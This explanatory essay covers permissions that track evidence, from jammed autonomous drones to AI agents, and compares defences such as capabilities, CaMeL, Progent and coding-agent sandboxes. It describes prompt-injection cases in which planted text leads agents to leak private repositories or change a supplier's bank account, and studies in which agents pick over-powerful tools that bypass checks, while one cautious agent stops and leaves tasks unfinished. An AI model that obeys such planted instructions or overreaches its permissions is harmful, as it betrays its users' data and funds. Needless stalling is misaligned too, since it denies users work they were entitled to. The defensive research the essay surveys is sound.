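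Evidence is thinner for drones that search without a chosen target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone, according to Tom's Hardware. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such weapons, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes.

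Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Similar software can also guide a drone to a target that a person picked, so these parts alone don't show whether the drone or a person chose the target.

On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, attributed the scattered strikes to Ukrainian jamming, according to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). He said one system over the city blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control, so the drones had to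 pick targets with their onboard systems. He added that Shahed drones that lose guidance normally search for a target until their fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different procedure that day.

This is one official's explanation, and Russia may have meant to hit the city centre anyway. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has also been equipping its Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, to navigate by stored map images when satellite signals fail. If Beskrestnov is right, the jamming stopped the drones from finding their assigned targets but did not remove their permission to attack.

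### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting that permission degrades. The weapon would regain it only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has corroborated that evidence, or an operator has given new input. Some missions may need more than one of these.

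Oktenli is mainly concerned with recovery. If the software restores permission to attack whenever a sensor reading rises above a threshold, a weapon whose reading hovers near that threshold will gain and lose permission repeatedly, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. A thermostat avoids a similar problem by switching the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so that tiny changes around 20°C don't keep restarting the boiler. Engineers call this gap hysteresis.

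Flapping is worse in a weapon because an enemy can cause it on purpose. A jammer's operator can give the weapon a clean signal by switching the jammer off for a few seconds. If the operator does this when a decoy is in front of the weapon's camera, the weapon regains permission just when it could be fooled. Oktenli adds that intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

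He sets out a procedure in four parts:

1. Developers state what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. The conditions may cover sensor health, position, the age of the data and protected sites. Legal and operational reviewers examine them before the weapon enters service.
2. Developers write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission. A mandatory failure takes effect immediately, but one clean video frame shouldn't cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones.
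3. The software ties a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the position estimate or the software version changes before the attack, the weapon has to qualify again.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule as an enemy would. They use pulsed jamming and record which permissions the weapon holds at each moment, to see whether any return too early.

In an invented example, a loitering munition circles while it looks for a target. It may attack air-defence vehicles if it has a reliable satellite position and a steady target track. Four minutes into the munition's search, an enemy starts jamming satellite signals for 40 seconds at a time, with five-second pauses. One version of the software restores permission to attack as soon as the signal returns. The other waits for 60 unbroken seconds of good evidence, during which the camera and an infrared sensor must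 agree on the target.

| Time | Event | Instant recovery | 60-second recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Jamming starts | Loses permission to attack | Loses permission to attack |
| 4:40 | Five-second pause, nothing in view | Regains permission until 4:45 | Still may not attack |
| 5:25 | Five-second pause, decoy in view | Regains permission and hits the decoy four seconds later | Still may not attack |
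| 6:10 | Jamming stops, real vehicle in view | Already destroyed | Starts counting good evidence |
| 7:10 | 60 seconds of good evidence | Already destroyed | May attack that vehicle |
| 7:15 | Vehicle drives under a bridge, another appears | Already destroyed | May not attack until the new track qualifies |

Slow recovery keeps the munition from being fooled by the decoy, but it also gives the real vehicle a minute to escape. Oktenli therefore sets no universal waiting time. A 60-second wait may suit a munition near civilians, but it would leave a ship defenceless against a missile 30 seconds away.

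The rule doesn't have to prohibit lock-on drones either. If a pilot chose a tank and the camera has never lost it, a designer could reasonably let the drone continue its attack after the link fails and have it abort if the track breaks. Under the Shahed procedure that Beskrestnov described, the drone instead starts looking for new targets once it has lost its guidance.

### Whether jamming would create a sanctuary

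An enemy who knows that jamming disarms these weapons could jam all the time to protect the area around each jammer. Oktenli answers that letting the weapon keep full permission to attack wouldn't defeat the jamming, and would only let it attack on bad evidence. He proposes that planners prepare a reduced mode before the mission. In this mode the weapon may lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe, track a target, relay data or return. It might be allowed to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other classes would require fresh confirmation from outside.

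Jamming can still protect a target from a weapon in this reduced mode. A munition that keeps watching an air-defence vehicle hasn't destroyed it, can't relay what it sees over a jammed link, and will eventually run out of fuel. The mode is most useful if the jamming is patchy or if another weapon can destroy the jammer, which reveals its position by transmitting.

Slow recovery also lets an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. In the example, a one-second burst every 50 seconds would keep resetting the 60-second count, so the enemy could disarm the munition for half an hour with 36 seconds of transmission. With instant recovery, the enemy would have to jam for the full 30 minutes. The short bursts would also be harder to locate. A designer could add up the clean seconds instead of requiring them in a row, but then an enemy could restore permission with a series of well-timed pauses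 in its jamming.

Letting the weapon attack when its own sensors agree makes the sanctuary smaller, but it removes the outside check while an enemy is interfering. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that nobody can recall the weapon at that point either.

Sensors can also agree and be wrong. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Oktenli himself warns that an enemy could slowly distort a drone swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks while the swarm's records stayed consistent. Waiting a minute wouldn't expose the distortion. Checking a second source would help only if the enemy couldn't corrupt both sources in the same way. Shared interference may have affected the Patriot batteries that agreed on a false missile in 2003.

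Carey's proposal relies less on evidence an enemy can manipulate. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a maximum level of autonomy for a set period. The weapon would carry this map from launch. When the period ended or the weapon crossed a boundary, it would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation. An onboard clock needs no outside signal, and neither does inertial navigation, which works out position from the weapon's own movements. The error in inertial navigation grows with time, so Carey would bar a weapon from acting autonomously in any cell where the error might be too large. The weapon would still need a rule like Oktenli's for its sensors, because the map can't be used to distinguish a tank from an ambulance.

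Carey also argues that jamming has made human approval of each strike unworkable as the main safeguard. The National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones suggests the claim is too sweeping, at least within a cable's reach.

### Permissions that depend on evidence for AI agents

An AI agent's permissions can also outlast the evidence that justified them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that recalculates those permissions as conditions change. The agent's owner first sets a ceiling that the software can't exceed. Beneath it, the software counts a piece of evidence *e* at time *t* only if it passes two tests:

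Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Suppose a trading agent passed an evaluation in a calm market, and prices then start to swing wildly. The result is still valid, because the evaluation was genuine and hasn't expired. But it no longer applies, because nobody tested the agent in such a market. The software then works out which claims, such as "safe for autonomous trading", the remaining evidence supports, and the owner's policy converts those claims into permissions.

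Each change in permissions also advances a counter called the authority epoch, and the software labels every action it approves with the current number. Suppose the software approves an order in epoch 41, and the agent's limit falls while the order waits in a queue. The counter moves to 42, and a gateway outside the agent refuses the order because it is still labeled 41. This is a looser form of Oktenli's third step because it ties an approval to a version of the agent's permissions rather than to one target track.

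Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The owner capped each order at $30,000, and the policy initially allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When the test switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated trades. The earlier permissions were restored when the market returned to its previous state. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the same evidence still allowed live trading, with a $5,000 limit. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect permissions. In another test, the gateway blocked an order from an earlier epoch before it reached the broker.

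These tests show that the code follows its design, but not that it would notice a real market disruption in time, because the tests supplied each change directly. Shajari wrote the system and the tests, and didn't compare the system with a well-built alternative. The paper suggests making permissions slower to return than to shrink, and using hysteresis to keep them from switching rapidly back and forth, but the experiments didn't test either measure. Without a delay, someone who could fake a short period of calm prices might get the $10,000 limit restored.

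The closest counterpart to jamming is what Shajari calls an authority-denial attack, in which someone creates false signs of trouble so that an agent keeps losing permissions. An attacker might plant instructions on a web page to set off the agent's prompt-injection monitor. The agent could ignore the instructions and still lose its right to trade. Shajari suggests acting at once on strong evidence, such as a failed cryptographic check, but seeking corroboration for ambiguous behaviour. A later version might also suspend only the affected tasks, but the prototype includes none of these defences.

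An attacker can also suppress a genuine warning. A munition can detect the loss of its satellite signal, but if no report of a market crash reaches the software, the epoch doesn't change and the agent keeps its old limit. Giving market reports a short expiry would help, because the agent's permissions would then also shrink when reports stopped arriving. But this would make denial of service easier, since an attacker would only have to block the reports.

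Faking market data doesn't necessarily cut the agent's connection to its owner, so the agent may still be able to ask a person to review its limits, while a jammed munition may be unable to contact its operator.

The owner also needs to choose the agent's reduced mode carefully. If the agent may only propose trades during a crash, it can't sell the shares it already holds without approval, and its owner may be asleep. The owner could let it sell existing holdings but not buy more. The agent could then sell at a bad price after a false alarm, so the owner might also cap how much it can sell before someone wakes up.

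## Least privilege, capabilities and permissions computed for each task

Shajari's software could lower a trading agent's permissions as conditions changed, but the agent's owner set the maximum. A maximum is harder to set for an agent that does many kinds of work, because permissions broad enough for all its tasks are too broad for most of them. For example, an agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open bug reports in one code repository. If it logs in to GitHub with one common type of token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository its user can access, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

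The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which applied it to users as well as programs. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses any access that nobody has explicitly granted. An administrator who forgets to grant a permission then tends to hear about it from the person whose work has stopped. In a system that allows everything not forbidden, a forgotten restriction interrupts nobody's work, so the gap may stay open until an attacker finds it.

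### Capabilities and the confused deputy

One way to apply these principles is an access list, which names the people and programs that may use a resource. Another is the capability, which Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966. It is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object, such as a file, and gives its holder the right to use it in certain ways. A program without a capability for a file can't open it, whoever is running the program.

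The difference matters when a program works on somebody else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so administrators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The system then did the following:

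1. The compiler asked to open the billing file for writing.
2. The system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and it did.
3. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the system had checked only the compiler's rights. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer had none for the billing file, so the attempt would have failed. The compiler would have used its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, so it would not have needed to determine whose authority applied.

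With access lists, a careful programmer can avoid the error by making the compiler check the customer's rights before it opens each file. But the programmer has to remember the check every time, and someone may be able to swap the file between the check and the write. Capabilities don't rule the error out either. If the compiler accepts a file name and searches its own capabilities for a match, it will still overwrite the billing file.

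*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, in which an attacker uses untrusted text to make an agent misuse its user's authority. In one attack on GitHub agents, a report in a public repository contained instructions to copy data from the user's private repositories and publish it. The agent's token gave it access to those repositories, which the attacker couldn't read. The compiler in the original confused deputy example at least received the file name in a known place, whereas an agent may encounter an instruction anywhere in the text it reads.

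*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tests how far capabilities help limit AI agents, using seL4, a small operating-system core that controls all access through capabilities. Alhindi ran each agent and each tool in its own compartment, so an agent could call only the tools for which it held a capability. An agent that can only read the inbox cannot make a payment, even if an email tricks it into trying.

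The test used AgentDojo, which gives agents tasks in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data they read. Alhindi used its banking and workplace-chat tasks with the model GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had access to every function, and in 7% when it had only those the task needed. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% with restricted access, though with only 37 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

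Every attack that still succeeded used functions the task needed. In about half of them the agent held the payment function because it had a bill to pay, and the attacker supplied a different recipient. The agent was still a confused deputy, but it had fewer permissions to misuse. A capability to pay only the electricity company would have stopped these attacks, if somebody knew the recipient in advance. Alhindi also took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's model solutions, and an administrator who doesn't know the solution would probably grant more.

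Narrow permissions can also combine into broader ones when agents work as a team. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle invoices. No single agent combined untrusted input, private data and the power to change things. One agent read the suppliers' emails and passed text to the others. Alhindi sent an email containing a genuine invoice and a request for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven runs that agent changed the account. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only fields such as the invoice number and total, and the request reached none of the agents in another 40 runs.

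### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

An agent that delegates part of its work to a sub-agent should pass on only the authority needed for that part. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced a token for this purpose, called a macaroon. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer, but can't remove existing ones.

This works because each signature becomes the key for the next. The issuer has a secret key *K* and uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or recover the key from the code. For a token with two caveats, *c*₁ and *c*₂, the signatures are

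*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature.

Suppose the traveller's purchasing agent holds a token with the caveat "at most $120" and the signature *s*₁. The agent adds "only at shop B", computes *s*₂ and gives the new token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can add "before noon" in the same way. To remove the shop restriction, it would need *s*₁, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₂. If it deletes the caveat anyway, the signature no longer matches. The payment service, which knows *K*, recomputes the chain and checks that the purchase satisfies every caveat.

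The sub-agent therefore receives no more authority through this token than its parent had. But it may also hold another token, and two narrow tokens can together allow an action that neither allows alone. Copies of a $120 token don't share one budget, so three sub-agents could spend $360 in total unless the payment service adds up their purchases.

Many web services use OAuth, a standard in which a user approves a fixed scope for an app. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that this suits agents badly, because an agent may need an action that nobody listed when the user consented, or may pass work to an agent nobody anticipated. They propose delegations that narrow at each step and carry conditions, such as permission to edit proposals but not budgets. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a model chooses the scope of a sub-agent's token, and cryptography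 prevents that scope from growing afterwards but can't correct it if the model made it too wide.

### Why organisations settled for broad roles

Most organisations assign permissions by role, so everyone in the finance department, for example, gets the permissions that finance staff might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that organisations accepted this compromise because setting permissions for each task a person did wasn't feasible. An accountant would have had to describe every task in advance and wait for someone to decide which permissions it required.

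As a result, many accounts and programs have far more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more than they needed. Many of these extra permissions cause no trouble while they go unused. An agent is riskier because planted text can make it use any permission it holds, including ones its user has forgotten.

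But agents also make finer control more practical. An agent usually receives its task in writing, so a program can read the task and compute its permissions before the agent starts. CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025, do this in different ways.

### CaMeL: planning before the agent reads the data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, builds on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

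1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, though they describe data and aren't references that grant access.
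4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might forbid the agent to email private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary but can't add a step to the program. If the colleague's address comes from the notes, however, an attacker could change it without changing the plan, and only the policy check could stop the attack.

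According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. CaMeL's designers report in the revised version of their paper that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. One difficulty is that some plans depend on the data. If the user writes "do what Alice's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the work without knowing what the email contains.

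Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when agents work together. They gave three agents CaMeL's separation of plan and data, but no security policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the entry as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

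Such cases were rare in their wider test, an AgentDojo variant for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with it on each agent, and never when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. With separate channels, the agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### Progent: rules that shrink unless someone approves

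*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the request about Alice's email as its example. Progent can handle such requests because its permissions can change as the agent learns more. It checks each tool call against a list of rules and refuses any call that no rule allows. The rules cover the details of a call as well as the tool, so one might allow Slack messages only to a particular person.

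1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the initial rules. At this stage the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails, look up the account and post messages.
3. A solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions with certainty, compares the old and new rules. It finds that the new ones allow more, so Progent asks for approval.
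4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it at once.
5. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If it fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the solver detects another expansion and Progent asks for approval again.

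On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a person would not have to answer many questions.

The 1.0% figure is weak evidence of how well the approval step works, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the result depended on the model writing sensible rules. When people reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded with automatic approval, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions that made them look useful for the task.

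Newer models are also harder to fool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes 20 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking tasks in which two 2026 models resisted every attack without any defence. A strict allowlist of payees therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, but it reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

| System | Part of AgentDojo | Successful attacks, without and with | Tasks completed, without and with |
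|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full benchmark | Nearly all stopped | 84%, 77% |
| Progent | Full benchmark | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Capabilities on seL4 | Banking and chat | 48%, 7% | 68%, 58% |
| Payee allowlist in *aiAuthZ* | 20 banking cases | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

The rows involve different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A static benchmark also can't show how a system would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

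### Predicting permissions from the written task

AgentDojo counts attacks and finished tasks but doesn't measure how well the permissions fit each task. In September 2026, Noyan measured this directly with 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of a set of 15 that included reading a database and emailing someone outside the company.

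Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The agent's department must be entitled to it, a classifier must predict from the written task that the agent needs it, and the permission must not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. Some departments are exempt from some of these prohibitions because their work requires the combination. Noyan trained a small language model as the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

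It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the test tasks and refused at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted unnecessary permissions in more tasks (42%) but refused necessary ones in fewer (11%). Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could rely on the system only if it refused something necessary in fewer than 10% of tasks and at least 90% of the permissions it granted were needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

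Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, the full system still removed 84.4% of permissions, weighted by risk, while department limits alone removed 27.9%. This favours task-based permissions, but the score also rises when the system removes permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

Some of the errors occurred because the permissions were too broad. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for database access, a single permission that covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan argues that a better classifier couldn't fix this, because no available permission separates the two. The company would first have to split database access into several permissions.

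### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent with more permissions than its task needs can cause trouble even without an attacker, because it may use the extra permissions on its own initiative. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 544 simulated scenarios, each offering six tools that could all complete the task, three ordinary and three more powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the personnel system's normal form or write directly to the database and bypass the system's checks. Parkinson and colleagues cite the paper's finding that 6 of 11 models used more powerful tools than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

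The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

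Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One small model made them slightly less often, but another's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Such training addresses what the user asks for, and the requests here were harmless. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

The count of six models depends partly on the setup. A later study reran the scenarios on eight models, including four of those six. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6%, while the two Qwen models stayed above 30%. Differences in how the two studies ran the models may explain the drops. The tendency looks real, but its size in any one model is uncertain.

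### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege partly in response to this finding. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within outer limits its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it has a reason to choose the less powerful tool and to return permissions early. A separate program, the issuer, enforces the limits even if the agent ignores these amounts.

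The cost per minute is

cost = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The power *w* might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* reflects how many of three dangerous properties the session has acquired: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data out. It is 1 with none of them, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

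In the proposal's example, an agent has to repair some public code. It has already read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public repository also gives it a way to send data out, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A slight rise in *h* makes this 14. The agent reads for six minutes, holds both permissions for another six and then returns them, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

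In another session, the agent receives a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It borrows read access to one private repository a minute, and its requests use increasing amounts of its budget because it keeps asking and now holds sensitive data. After eight repositories, it doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. When it tries to publish, the issuer refuses because the session would then have all three properties. The issuer still refuses after the agent loses access to the private repositories, since their contents may remain in its memory.

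The fixed prohibition therefore stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read. The same prohibition would block an honest request to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. The prohibition also relies on correct labels, because the issuer may allow the leak if someone marks a tool as unable to send data out when it can. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent working.

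The figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody seems to have tested the full system. But Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether agents respond to visible prices. This is the study that reran the 544 scenarios. It added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10", and in some runs also told the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. Nothing enforced the labels or the instruction. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the test:

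| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the over-privileged choices, as the original study defined them, but mostly by delaying the agent's use of powerful tools. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Combining the labels with the instruction worked much better, but the agent still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

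Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made an over-privileged choice, but without extra help it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be the right behaviour for an agent with access to payroll, though its user would still have to do the work.

### Ambiguous and manipulated requests

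All these systems can enforce a scope mechanically once they have one, but deciding what a task needs takes judgment, which is harder when the request is vague. A program can derive one recipient and one amount from "pay the £80 electricity bill to my usual supplier". If the request is "sort out my overdue bills", the agent has to find the recipients and amounts in the user's email, where an attacker may have put a false bill. A rule that allows payment to whoever sent a bill would then also allow payment to the attacker.

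Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can allow too much if a request is ambiguous or the user approves the wrong expansion of permissions. In their Slack example, the user has to judge whether reading recent emails is a reasonable addition, and it is, because Alice's email asked for a summary. If an attacker had sent that email in Alice's name, the proposed rules and the approval request could look the same.

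Progent and CaMeL both assume that the user's original request is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when the user types the request, but companies also create tasks from customer complaints and support tickets. A ticket might include the line "you will need to export the customer database to investigate this". Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker manipulates the task description. Calculating the scope before the agent starts doesn't help if the attacker wrote part of the task.

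Fixed limits offer some protection because they don't depend on how a ticket is worded. The department limits in Noyan's system would stop a marketing agent from getting payroll access, however persuasive the ticket. But such limits are coarse. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the forbidden combinations to everything a department was entitled to, this reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use both, but hasn't tested this.

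Asking a person can resolve the ambiguity, but it takes staff time. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a day and the small classifier made errors at the same rate as in Noyan's test, about 210 tasks would lack a permission they needed. Staff who had to approve that many requests might start granting whole roles again. About 230 tasks would have a permission they didn't need, and the agent would carry on with those without asking anyone. Even so, one or two unnecessary permissions on 230 tasks would expose the company less than a full role on all 1,000.

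When a person decides whether to approve a request, Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the original task and the permissions requested, because planted text may have shaped the agent's own account. A request for 22 private repositories during a summary of public bug reports looks wrong whatever reason the agent gives, but a request to pay one new supplier during "sort out my overdue bills" looks normal, so the user would have to check the supplier. It would be safer for the agent to ask which companies to pay and how much before it opens any email, because no attacker has influenced the question yet. However, the user may have wanted an agent so that they wouldn't have to look up those details.

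## Coding agents: from approval prompts to sandboxes

A coding agent writes software on a developer's computer and runs commands there to test it. Those commands can also delete files, install programs or send data over the internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the developer before it ran a command or changed a file. Each prompt covered one action, so nobody had to predict what a task would need.

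### Why approval prompts failed

Developers approved almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

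Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real developers would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for prompts. But even if real developers were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

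Reading the prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 31 that involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Another 80 involved actions the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

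By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of active users had also written their own rules for which commands to allow, and many of these rules allowed every command beginning with "python". This seemingly narrow rule lets the agent do almost anything the user can, because it can run any Python program.

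*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rule among a "sizable minority" of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

Better rules can reduce the problem. When a user of OpenCode, another coding agent, chooses "always allow" for a command that saves a version of the code, it allows only that kind of command, not everything the same program can do, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). But OpenCode has no sandbox, so if an allowed command does something unexpected, the operating system won't stop it.

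### A sandbox's limits on files and network destinations

A sandbox lets an agent run commands without asking, as long as they stay within limits on files and network destinations. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only in the project folder and any others the user adds, and can connect only to approved internet addresses. Codex also confines changes to the working folder, and it blocks network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

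The operating system enforces the file limit. Suppose an agent runs a test script that tries to add a line to a file outside the project. The script has to ask the operating system to open that file for writing, and the operating system refuses because Seatbelt, a built-in macOS feature, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool, has already restricted the script to certain folders. The same restriction applies to any program the script starts. A misleading command name doesn't get around it, because the operating system checks the file access itself.

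Claude Code limits network access by sending traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The agent can't change the list of approved addresses from inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why an agent needs both limits:

- With only the file limit, a hijacked agent could read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so the network limit has to prevent this leak.
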